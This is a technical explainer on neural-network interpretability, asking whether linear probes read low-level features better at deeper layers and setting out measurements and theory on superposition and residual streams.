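# Do low-level features become easier to read linearly as a network gets deeper?

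## Residual streams, features and what a linear probe measures

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations, which are a list of numbers, and computes new ones. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. A common picture is a hierarchy in which early layers detect simple properties, such as an edge or a word's part of speech, and later layers build complex ones out of them. This picture doesn't specify what happens to a simple property after the network has computed it. Later layers may carry it unchanged, or they may keep improving its representation, so that a simple readout fitted to layer 20 recovers the property more accurately than the same kind of readout fitted to layer 5.

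### The residual update

In older networks each layer replaced the activations it received. A residual network keeps them and adds to them:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

Here x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, often with thousands of entries, and F is a function with its own learned weights at each layer. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Some deletion is plausible because the stream is crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The paper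 also reports hints that some neurons and attention heads read information from the stream and write back its negative.

The transformer, the architecture of today's language models, keeps one residual stream for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its F has two parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update at position i as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

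mid(i) = x(i) + Attn(x(1), ..., x(i))

new(i) = mid(i) + MLP(mid(i))

The attention sublayer has several heads. Each head assigns a weight to position i and every earlier position, linearly transforms their vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at position i. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number to get its neurons' activations. Each neuron then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. In modern models, a normalisation step before each sublayer rescales the vector, so the sublayer's output depends mostly on the stream's direction and much less on its length, which tends to grow with depth.

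Residual image networks (ResNets) follow the same rule, except that they also apply a non-linear function to the stream itself, so what a layer has written can change even if no later layer adds to it.

A property written to the residual stream may not stay readable by a linear readout, even though each sublayer adds its output to the stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector v at one layer does not simply shift the stream ten layers later by v, because every sublayer in between responds non-linearly to the change. Whether linear readouts keep working at depth has to be tested by experiment.

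### Features, circuits and what counts as low-level

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, in the simplest case as a direction in activation space. If features with directions W1, W2 and so on are present with strengths v1, v2 and so on, the activation vector is v1·W1 + v2·W2 + ... *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the map from strengths to activation vector has to be linear. The strengths are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input.

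A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than d features by using directions that overlap slightly. In the smallest example in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, it stored only the two most important. When each was rarely active, it began to store the others too, which caused interference. If each feature j has value vj and is written along a direction Wj of length 1, projecting the activation vector onto W1 gives v1 plus, for every other active feature j, vj times the overlap of Wj with W1. This projection can therefore be a noisy measure of v1 even when the network has written the feature perfectly.

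Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One such decomposition, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2023, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced several circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1. One combines wheel and window detectors into a car detector, and another uses curve detectors to build detectors for circles and spirals. Circuits give "low-level" a precise meaning: feature A is lower-level than feature B if the network computes B from A. Curves are therefore lower-level than circles, regardless of which seems simpler.

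Experimenters seldom know the circuit that computes a property, so they label properties low-level or high-level by intuition, for instance treating grammar as low and meaning as high. These labels may not match what the network does. It may compute a property that linguists consider basic from others they consider advanced, or not use it at all. Some cases are ambiguous even when the circuit is known. Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors in one layer of InceptionV1 get most of their input from earlier, cruder curve detectors. One could describe this as a single low-level feature improving with depth or as two features, the second built from the first, and the weights alone don't determine which description is better.

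### Linear probes and how they mislead

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a simple way to measure what a linear classifier can read from a layer. The researcher freezes the network, records its activations h at one layer for many inputs, and fits a classifier softmax(W·h + b) to predict a chosen label from them, where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Repeating this at every layer shows how the label's readability changes with depth.

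The curve can show different measures. Accuracy is the share of examples not used to fit the probe that it labels correctly. For a numerical property, the usual measure is R-squared, the fraction of the property's variance that the best linear prediction explains. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, even if a later layer moves the two classes further apart. The margin, which is the distance from the probe's decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified examples, can capture this further separation. Margins must be divided by the typical size of the activations before they are compared between layers, because larger activations alone would widen the margin.

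Unlike the thermometers to which Alain and Bengio compared them, probes learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's score comes from its own learning. They tested probes on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, and on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these random tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it was much better at memorising but only 0.1 points more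 accurate on the real task.

The comparison between layers bears directly on depth. These are the results for the linear probe, with the control column worked out from the other two where necessary:

| Representation | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

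From layer 1 to layer 2, the probe's accuracy on part of speech falls slightly, but its selectivity rises, entirely because accuracy on the control task drops by six points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is less accessible in layer 2, so a probe there has to rely on something closer to grammar. That is a reasonable account of what kind of evidence the probe uses, but it doesn't show that linear information about part of speech grew.

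*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word a single fixed tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solver therefore only memorises, and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own prompting-based probe was the least selective of those compared on the control task, which contradicted its other tests. It attributes this to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the representation, which reflects the effort of learning the probe as well as its errors.

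Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents it in its original form. The better recent applications fit the control to the specific confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Because states from early in the chain succeed more often, a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

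An untrained network is another useful baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and its random layers alone cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. Some of the rise in probe accuracy with depth therefore comes from the architecture alone. Zhang and Bowman (2018), whose work Hewitt and Liang summarise, found untrained language encoders almost as good as trained ones for part-of-speech probing, but the trained encoders did clearly better when the probe had few training examples.

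Small samples can also make a probe's score misleading. In d dimensions, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 points in general position. With 4,000 sentences and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, it will fit even random labels perfectly on its training data. Testing on held-out data reveals this overfitting, but overfitting also lowers the held-out scores, possibly by different amounts at different layers. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a standard image network, they averaged each channel over its width and height, which left the probe with 256 inputs near the bottom of the network and 2,048 near the top. A transformer avoids this problem because its stream has the same width at every layer.

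### Total information and linear information

A later layer may make information about the input easier to read, but it cannot add any in Shannon's sense. It computes only from what the earlier layer gave it, and that computation can lose information about the input. The data-processing inequality states that if the later layer's output Z depends on the input X only through the earlier layer's output Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

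Language models may also preserve all the information in their input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the usual kind of language model, almost surely gives any two different prompts different final vectors at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Someone could still make two prompts collide deliberately, for example by giving two words the same embedding, but billions of comparisons across six models found no collisions. However, two vectors may differ by very little. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the theorem and identifies the difficulty as computing the inverse efficiently, that is, recovering the prompt from the vectors. So the total information about the prompt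 can stay the same at every depth while its format changes completely.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure that is sensitive to format. Choose a family V of predictors that an observer may use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average error (the negative log of the probability given to the right answer) that any member of V achieves when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it achieves without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

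I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, I_V equals R-squared times the variance of Y. Linear information is therefore usable information for an observer restricted to linear readouts, and the data-processing inequality does not apply to it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message holds as much Shannon information as the plain text, but decrypting it makes far more of that information usable. They also bound the error of estimating I_V from a sample. In the linear case, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the square of the largest vector length.

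Exclusive or (XOR) is the simplest example of a layer creating linear information. Let a and b be independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let f = a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The stream holds a and b along separate directions. Together they determine f, so the stream contains the full one bit of information about f.

| a | b | f = a XOR b | c = a AND b | a + b − 2c |
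|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No linear classifier on a and b gets all four rows right. It would have to give a positive score p·a + q·b + r to the two middle rows and a negative one to the outer rows. The middle rows require p + r > 0 and q + r > 0, which add up to p + q + 2r > 0. The outer rows require r < 0 and p + q + r < 0, which add up to p + q + 2r < 0, a contradiction. The rule "a + b is above one half" fails only on the last row, so the best accuracy is 75%. R-squared, by contrast, is 0, because f has no correlation with a or with b. A probe fitted in the usual way, by minimising log loss, assigns a probability of one half to every row.

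Now let one MLP neuron compute c = max(0, a + b − 1), which is a AND b, and write it to the stream along a third direction. The last column shows that f = a + b − 2c, a linear readout with no errors. Accuracy goes from 75% to 100% and R-squared from 0 to 1, although the total information about f is one bit before and after. If the neuron writes c twice as strongly, accuracy can't rise any further, but the best available margin grows from about 0.20 to 0.29. (Researchers have gone looking for XORs of this kind in language models.)

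When a probe's score at a single token rises with depth, the cause can be attention moving information between positions as well as computation at that position. The data-processing inequality covers all the positions of a layer taken together, but a probe usually reads only one. In "the river bank", the starting vector at "bank" is the same as it would be in a sentence about money, apart from any encoding of its position. Once an attention head copies information from "river", the stream at "bank" contains information that was not there before in any format, and even an unrestricted observer of that position would be better at telling which sense of "bank" is meant. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to probe the earlier positions too, or choose a property that the token's own starting vector already determines.

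## Two accounts of a low-level feature's path through a network, and what each predicts

A probe's score for a low-level feature can rise with depth even if no layer changes that feature after the network first writes it. To interpret a rise, we therefore need to define each account precisely and state the assumptions behind its predictions.

### The gating account

In the gating account, a network writes a low-level feature once. After that the feature is either present or absent, and it switches higher-level modules on or off. Olah put this most plainly in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides of a 2020 conference talk, where he compared an image network to a computer program with variables such as is_window, is_wheel and is_car. To understand the program, one first identifies what each variable (each neuron) stands for, then reads the weights connecting them. By then his team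 understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

The car detector that Olah and colleagues traced in InceptionV1 fits this description. It is a single neuron in a middle-to-late layer. It looks for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and it also takes input from car-body detectors. Leaving out the separate weights for each position, the neuron computes

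car = max(0, w1·window + w2·body + w3·wheel − t)

The neuron works like an AND gate if the threshold t is high, because no single part can activate it, and like an OR gate if t is low, because any one part is enough.

Olah's slides report two tests of such circuits. When his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. They also wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers without training, and the resulting curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. Both results support the gating account's description of the wiring, but neither test measured how accurately a linear readout could recover a curve at each depth.

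InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so each layer passes on only what it computes from its inputs. Even the car feature has its own neuron in only one layer, and the network then spreads it over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. For a transformer, the gating account needs the extra assumption that a feature stays in the stream once the network has written it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case. Features 1 and 2 are in the stream by layer L. The MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, for example with an AND, into feature 3, and all three remain in the stream at layer L+4. Separate sparse autoencoders for each layer would list 13 features, counting each one again at every layer where it persists. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several layers at once,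 would ideally list three.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) states the same assumption formally. It supposes that projecting the residual stream onto some direction v separates inputs with a binary property C from inputs without it. It also supposes that setting this projection to a value typical of the other class changes the model's output just as changing C in the input would. Both conditions hold for the same v at every layer between some layer a and a later layer b. The paper argues from its experiments that such directions exist in a real model, and its example is a direction for whether the indirect object's name comes first or second in a sentence.

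Later circuit research often uses features found by sparse autoencoders in place of neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used pairs of inputs that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A feature's indirect effect is the change in log P(are) − log P(is) when the model runs on the first input with that feature set to its value on the second. Marks and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients and kept the features and connections with the largest effects. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it.

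Their circuit for inputs like "The athlete that the managers like" detects the subject's number and promotes the matching verb forms. In a parallel pathway, detectors for clause boundaries help move the number information to the end of the relative clause. This is a modern form of the gating account, with two qualifications. The sparse autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the missed part of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Feature activations are also continuous numbers, so the circuit is consistent with a number feature that gets more accurate with depth.

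Olah and colleagues also accept that a meaningful feature can be "noisy or imperfect", as they put it in their glossary. Images that activate a curve detector only moderately tend to contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle, so the detector's output is graded. In the dog-head circuit, detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other at several successive steps, which sharpens the contrast between them. Treating a feature as simply present or absent is therefore an idealisation, and the predictions for probes depend on how far real features depart from it.

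### The consolidation account

According to the consolidation account, linear information about a low-level feature keeps growing in layers after the one that first computes it. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) drew a similar contrast for features in general in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They proposed that a group of successive layers works on the same features, with the first layer making a rough estimate and the others refining it. In what they call the representation view, each layer instead computes a new and more abstract set of features.

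They wanted to explain why residual networks tolerate damage so well. Earlier experimenters had removed single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, and its error on a ten-class image task rose to about 90%, the same as guessing. In residual networks, removing almost any layer had little effect, and so did many reorderings of the layers in a 110-layer network. If every layer built a new level of features from the one before, these edits should have ruined the output. The experimenters explained the results differently, proposing that a residual network behaves like an average of many shallower networks.

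Greff and colleagues gave their proposal a mathematical form. Let A be the value a feature is converging to, and a(k) its value after block k, where a block is a few layers with a residual connection around them. The blocks preserve the feature's identity if

E[a(k) − A] = 0

so that every estimate is correct on average over the inputs, even if it is noisy. Because a residual block computes a(k) = a(k−1) + F, the added term F must then average zero. They also derived the best way to combine an old estimate with a new one. If the two errors are independent and have variances v_old and v_new, the combination with the smallest error variance is

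(v_new · old + v_old · new) / (v_old + v_new)

The noisier estimate gets the smaller weight. The combined estimate has variance v_old · v_new / (v_old + v_new), which is lower than both v_old and v_new.

To test the condition, they ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ResNet, whose blocks form four stages of constant width. In the first three stages, the average error stayed close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. This doesn't show that the features became more accurate, because A is the value the network arrives at, not a known property of the image. If the stage's last output is used as A, random additions with zero mean would also pass the test, since the distance to the final value shrinks as fewer additions remain. Probing for a known property would give more direct evidence.

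Greff and colleagues also expected low-level representations to need little refinement, because they are relatively simple. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) reports a consistent pattern in an image network. For simple features, such as colour detectors, the residual branch, which carries the existing vector forward, already holds nearly all the information after the third block. For complex features, that branch and the blocks' own computations both contribute gradually. A simple feature is lower-level than a given complex feature only if the network uses it to compute the complex one.

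*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) asks whether deeper models compose more features into higher-order computations or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Across 132 models, depth predicted benchmark performance even after controlling for other aspects of scale. Either use of depth could produce that correlation, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the models.

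### Three versions of what happens after the first write

The probe curve that the gating account predicts depends on how exact the first write is and on what else the higher-level modules use.

In version A, the network writes the feature once and exactly. Probe accuracy jumps at that layer and then stays flat, or falls if later layers overwrite the feature. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports curves that level off this way. In transformers trained on artificial tree-structured sequences with known hidden variables, linear probes for those variables stopped improving by the middle layer, while prediction of the last token kept improving through the second half of the network.

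In version B, the first write is noisy, and higher-level modules also use evidence that tends to occur with the feature. A car detector with strong input from windows and a car body can fire even if the wheel signal is weak. Cars usually have visible wheels, so the car feature carries information about wheels, and a linear probe for wheels can use it. The probe improves even though no later layer changes the wheel feature. This improvement is a side effect of detecting cars and is compatible with the gating account.

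In version C, which is consolidation proper, later layers rewrite the low-level feature itself. For example, a later module might combine the noisy wheel signal with other evidence, such as the windows, and write a correction along the wheel feature's own direction. Versions B and C can use the same evidence but differ in where the network stores the result.

A feature can also appear gradually because two layers each compute part of it. Lindsey and colleagues note that a model with more layers than a computation has steps could split one step between two layers, which then operate almost in parallel. A probe would become more accurate from one layer to the next, even though neither layer would be correcting the other's output.

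### When a later layer can raise the probe's accuracy

To see what a later layer has to contribute, suppose that half of all inputs contain the feature and that a readout measures it with normally distributed noise. The separation d' is the difference between the readout's average with the feature and its average without it, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The best cutoff is halfway between the two averages and classifies a fraction Φ(d'/2) of inputs correctly, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For d' = 2, this is Φ(1), or about 84%.

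Amplifying this readout doesn't help, because the noise grows by the same factor as the difference between the averages. If a later neuron thresholds it, outputting 1 above the cutoff and 0 below, the signal looks clean but is still wrong for 16% of inputs. No other function of the same readout can exceed 84% accuracy. Lindsey and colleagues discuss crosscoder features whose strength builds up over several layers, and one explanation they consider is that one layer produces the feature and the next amplifies it. If so, the growing strength would not mean that linear information is growing.

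R-squared is slightly less strict than accuracy because reshaping the readout can, by itself, raise R-squared by a small amount. The original readout has an R-squared of 0.50. Thresholding the readout lowers R-squared to 0.47, but applying the best S-shaped function raises it to 0.55, because the function's outputs lie closer to 0 and 1.

A second readout with the same separation and independent noise does help. Adding the two doubles the difference between the averages but increases the noise only by a factor of √2, so d' rises to 2.83 and accuracy to 92%. The gain is smaller if the two readouts share some of their noise:

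| What later layers add to a readout with d' = 2 | d' of the sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An amplified copy | 2.00 | 84% |
| A second readout, noise correlation 0.5 | 2.31 | 88% |
| A second readout, independent noise | 2.83 | 92% |
| Three more readouts, independent noise | 4.00 | 98% |

The second readout must also be one that a linear probe could not use at the earlier layer. Otherwise, a probe fitted there would already have combined the two readouts and scored 92%. The new evidence must therefore reach the position through attention or come from a non-linear computation at the position itself.

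A network can also raise the score by removing interference non-linearly. Let z be the feature, 0 or 1, and let the readout be r = z + (a XOR b), where a and b are unrelated features also in the stream. A linear probe on r, a and b can at best classify seven of the eight equally likely combinations correctly and reach an R-squared of 0.50. Once an MLP neuron computes c = a AND b, the sum r − a − b + 2c equals z exactly, so accuracy and R-squared can both reach 1. This example is contrived, but features in superposition also interfere with one another.

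Version B can improve a probe's accuracy as much as an independent second readout would. Suppose that half of all images contain wheels, half contain a car, and the two agree in 90% of images. The wheel readout has d' = 2, and the network computes an exact car feature from windows and bodies alone. A linear probe for wheels then uses a lower cutoff when there is a car and a higher one when there isn't, and it is right 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the wheel readout alone. In images where wheels and cars disagree, such as a photograph of a wheelbarrow, the probe is right only 46% of the time. Testing on such images can show that a probe depends on context, but it can't distinguish version B from version C, because a later layer that used the car feature to rewrite the wheel feature could introduce the same errors.

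### Measurements that separate the versions

A probe refitted at every layer will use any feature that correlates with wheels. One can instead reuse an early probe's direction at later layers, adjusting only the cutoff. In the car example, this reused probe stays at 84% under version B, while the refitted one reaches 93%. Under version C, both improve. The test assumes that the feature keeps its direction, which may be false. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most crosscoder features were much more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. They suggest that MLPs pass many features on unchanged but along a different axis. If so, a reused probe could get worse even though the feature had not degraded.

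One can also examine what later layers write along the feature's direction. Under version C, these writes must predict the feature better than the value already in the stream does. A layer whose write depends only on that value may be amplifying, thresholding or cancelling the feature, but it adds no evidence about the feature.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that successive layers partly cancelled each other in five of seven model families. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In those families, vectors from successive layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. Layers further apart mostly added unrelated or slightly aligned vectors. The cancelling was absent early in training and developed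 during pretraining, so it isn't a fixed consequence of the architecture.

Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes along the 50 strongest directions in the previous layer's output, which account for at least 15% of that output's variance. Where the layers opposed each other, the responses clustered near −1, which cancels the change completely, and near +0.5, which adds half as much again. Between layers that did not oppose each other, most responses were near 0, as version A predicts for a feature that later layers leave unchanged. A response of +0.5 is consistent with consolidation, but also with simple amplification.

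The cancelling suggests a possibility that neither account includes. Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer deletes the wrong ones after attention has brought in more context. For instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the final "202" of "1,808,202", and the next layer would delete "hundred" and "thousand". They did not test this hypothesis directly. If it is right, a probe for the correct candidate could improve for one layer, as false alarms disappear, and then level off.

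The distribution of values along the feature's direction is another clue, though an ambiguous one. A mixture of equal parts of two normal distributions with the same spread has one peak up to d' = 2 and two peaks above that. At d' = 2.83, the valley between the peaks is about 28% lower than the peaks. Under version C, a single broad peak can therefore split in two as evidence accumulates. But thresholding also creates two peaks, without making the feature more accurate, so a two-peaked distribution has to be checked against the true labels.

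Erasure edits a layer's activations so that no linear probe there can predict the property. Under version A, the feature doesn't come back. Under version B, information about wheels can partly return through a car feature that later layers compute from windows. Under version C, later layers with their own evidence of wheels can write the wheel feature again along its old direction. Such a recovery would not prove that later layers normally improve the feature. When Patrawala and colleagues cancelled one layer's entire contribution, the next layer's output pointed partly in the missing direction, especially in early layers. They caution that such an extreme edit creates states that don't occur in ordinary use, and that a separate self-repair mechanism may cause the response.

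The most direct way to separate versions B and C is to project the higher-level features' directions out of the stream before fitting the probe. In the example, removing the car feature brings the wheel probe back from 93% to 84% under version B, but the improvement remains under version C because the network has already corrected the wheel feature itself. The projection must be done at the layer the probe reads. Removing the car feature earlier may prevent a later layer from using it to correct the wheel feature, in which case the improvement would disappear under version C too.

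Erasing all linear information about cars would also damage the wheel feature, because a good wheel feature predicts cars. The experimenter should project out only the directions along which the network writes the higher-level features. If these overlap with the wheel direction, the projection also removes some of the wheel signal. If the experimenter misses a relevant feature, such as one for bicycles, some of the rise will remain even under version B.

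The table gives each version's predictions, assuming that the feature's direction stays stable with depth and that the higher-level directions don't overlap with it.

| Measurement | A: one exact write | B: noisy write, correlated higher-level features | C: later layers rewrite the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe refitted at each layer | Jumps, then stays flat; falls if later layers overwrite the feature | Rises as the higher-level features appear | Rises as later layers add evidence or remove interference |
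| Early probe direction reused at later layers | Flat until later layers overwrite the feature | Flat, while the refitted probe improves | Rises along with the refitted probe |
| Later writes along the feature's direction | None, apart from any deletion | None that add evidence about the feature | Writes that correct earlier errors |
| Values along the feature's direction | Two narrow peaks from the start | Graded or overlapping, with no change in depth | Overlap shrinks with depth; two peaks may emerge |
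| Recovery after erasure | None | Partial, along the higher-level features' directions | Along the feature's own direction, if later layers have other evidence |
| Removal of the higher-level features' directions | No effect | The rise vanishes | The rise survives |

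## Theory: how layers can raise or lower linear information

### How one layer removes interference

A later layer can remove some of the interference that superposition causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores only their difference h = f1 − f2. The best linear readout of f1 from h has an R-squared of 0.50, because f2 contributes as much variance to h as f1 does. If a neuron then computes max(0, h), known as a ReLU, it outputs 0 when only f2 is active. Its output equals f1 except when both features are active and cancel out, which happens on 0.25% of inputs. Once the neuron writes its output to the stream, R-squared rises to about 0.95.

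The rule "h is above one half" already classified 99.75% of inputs correctly, and the neuron makes the same mistakes, so accuracy doesn't change. An experimenter would therefore see a large gain at this layer when plotting R-squared but not when plotting accuracy.

A non-linear layer often has a lot of interference to remove. According to Shi and colleagues, for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow nearly quadratically with the number of active features. With sparse optimisation, a non-linear method that searches for the few features that best explain a vector, the number of dimensions only has to grow linearly, up to a logarithmic factor. A crowded stream can therefore hold features that a linear probe reads badly but later layers could recover.

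### Computing with overlapping features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute more new features than it has neurons. In its main task, Universal AND, the input has m features, each 0 or 1, with at most s active. The layer must make the AND of every pair linearly readable. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair of features a and b, computing max(0, a + b − 1), which takes about 50 million neurons for 10,000 features.

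The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two of those features are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

For example, take 10,000 neurons and let each connect to each feature with a probability of 5%. A feature then has about 500 neurons and a pair shares about 25, of which a given third feature connects to only one or two. The average readout is as follows:

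| Active features | Correct AND | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair | 1 | 1.00 |
| Both members and one unrelated feature | 1 | 1.05 |
| One member and one unrelated feature | 0 | 0.05 |
| Two unrelated features | 0 | 0.0025 |

Individual pairs can do worse than these averages. If s stays fixed, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons d, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² neurons, multiplied by a factor that grows only with powers of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the formal theorem requires a width of about √m/ε². (The paper's abstract gives the larger figure m^(2/3), which is also the width needed when many such layers follow one another.)

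*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that this kind of compression has a limit. The proof considers networks that must compute any chosen ordered list of m' ANDs. There are at least m'! such lists, so the weights need about log(m'!) bits, or roughly m' log m', to specify one. If the network consists of a few n × n matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, n must be at least of order √(m' log m'). A network of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, although it could represent exponentially many. The limit holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. It doesn't apply to Universal AND, which is one fixed function, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute.

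Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes within a factor of √(log m') of their limit. When each input feature is used in only a few ANDs, they give every output its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. The network adds both inputs of an AND in that output's channel and subtracts 1, so the result is positive only when both inputs are active. They report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by gradient descent.

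### Why deep networks need steps that clean features up

The readout errors in the table are harmless if no other layer follows. But if another layer computes ANDs from these values, its input includes the errors, and the new layer adds its own interference. Hänni and colleagues point out that the error can then grow exponentially with depth. If each layer multiplied an error of 0.01 by 1.5, the error would reach 0.58 after ten layers, which is too large to tell a 0 from a 1.

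They therefore alternate computing layers with error-correction layers. The correcting layer assigns every feature a new code, a pattern of +1s and −1s on about √(d/s) randomly chosen neurons. It works in three steps:

1. It reads each feature along its old direction, which gives a value close to 0 or 1.
2. It multiplies the feature's code by that value and adds up the results for all features.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest integer between −2 and 2.

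A few ReLUs can do the rounding. For instance, 3·max(0, x − 1/3) − 3·max(0, x − 2/3) equals 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3. A clean sum of codes contains only integers, so rounding removes any total error smaller than 1/3.

The method fails at a neuron if more than two active features push it in the same direction, or if the small readout errors add up to more than 1/3. The second condition limits how many features a layer can handle. Each neuron takes part in the codes of about m/√(sd) features. Their errors have random signs, so a neuron's total error is about ε times the square root of that number. With ε near 1/√d and s fixed, the total error stays small as long as m is below about d^1.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a layer of 10,000 neurons could clean as many as a million features. A network of width about m^(2/3) that alternates the two kinds of layer can carry out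 a circuit whose depth is any polynomial in m. It uses twice as many layers as the circuit and makes errors on only a negligible fraction of inputs.

Adler and Shavit also remove noise between steps. They recover a feature from a compressed vector by averaging the neurons in its code. An active feature gives a value near 1 and an inactive one a value of order 1/log m, so a threshold at one half separates them. For inputs with at most two active features, their construction has no errors and can be repeated to any depth. The resources it needs grow quickly with the number of active features, v, by a factor that includes 2^v.

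*Circuits in Superposition* extends the approach from logic gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one. The unwanted terms are roughly orthogonal random vectors, so the length of their sum grows with the square root of the number of terms.

In a network built this way, a probe's R-squared and margin would fall at each computing layer and recover at each correcting layer, while its accuracy could stay at 100% throughout. Rounding, like any threshold, can't repair a feature that the network computed incorrectly in the first place. Because the new codes are random, a probe direction fitted before the correction would not read the cleaned copy. In a residual network, the noisy copy would stay in the stream beside the new one unless a layer deleted it.

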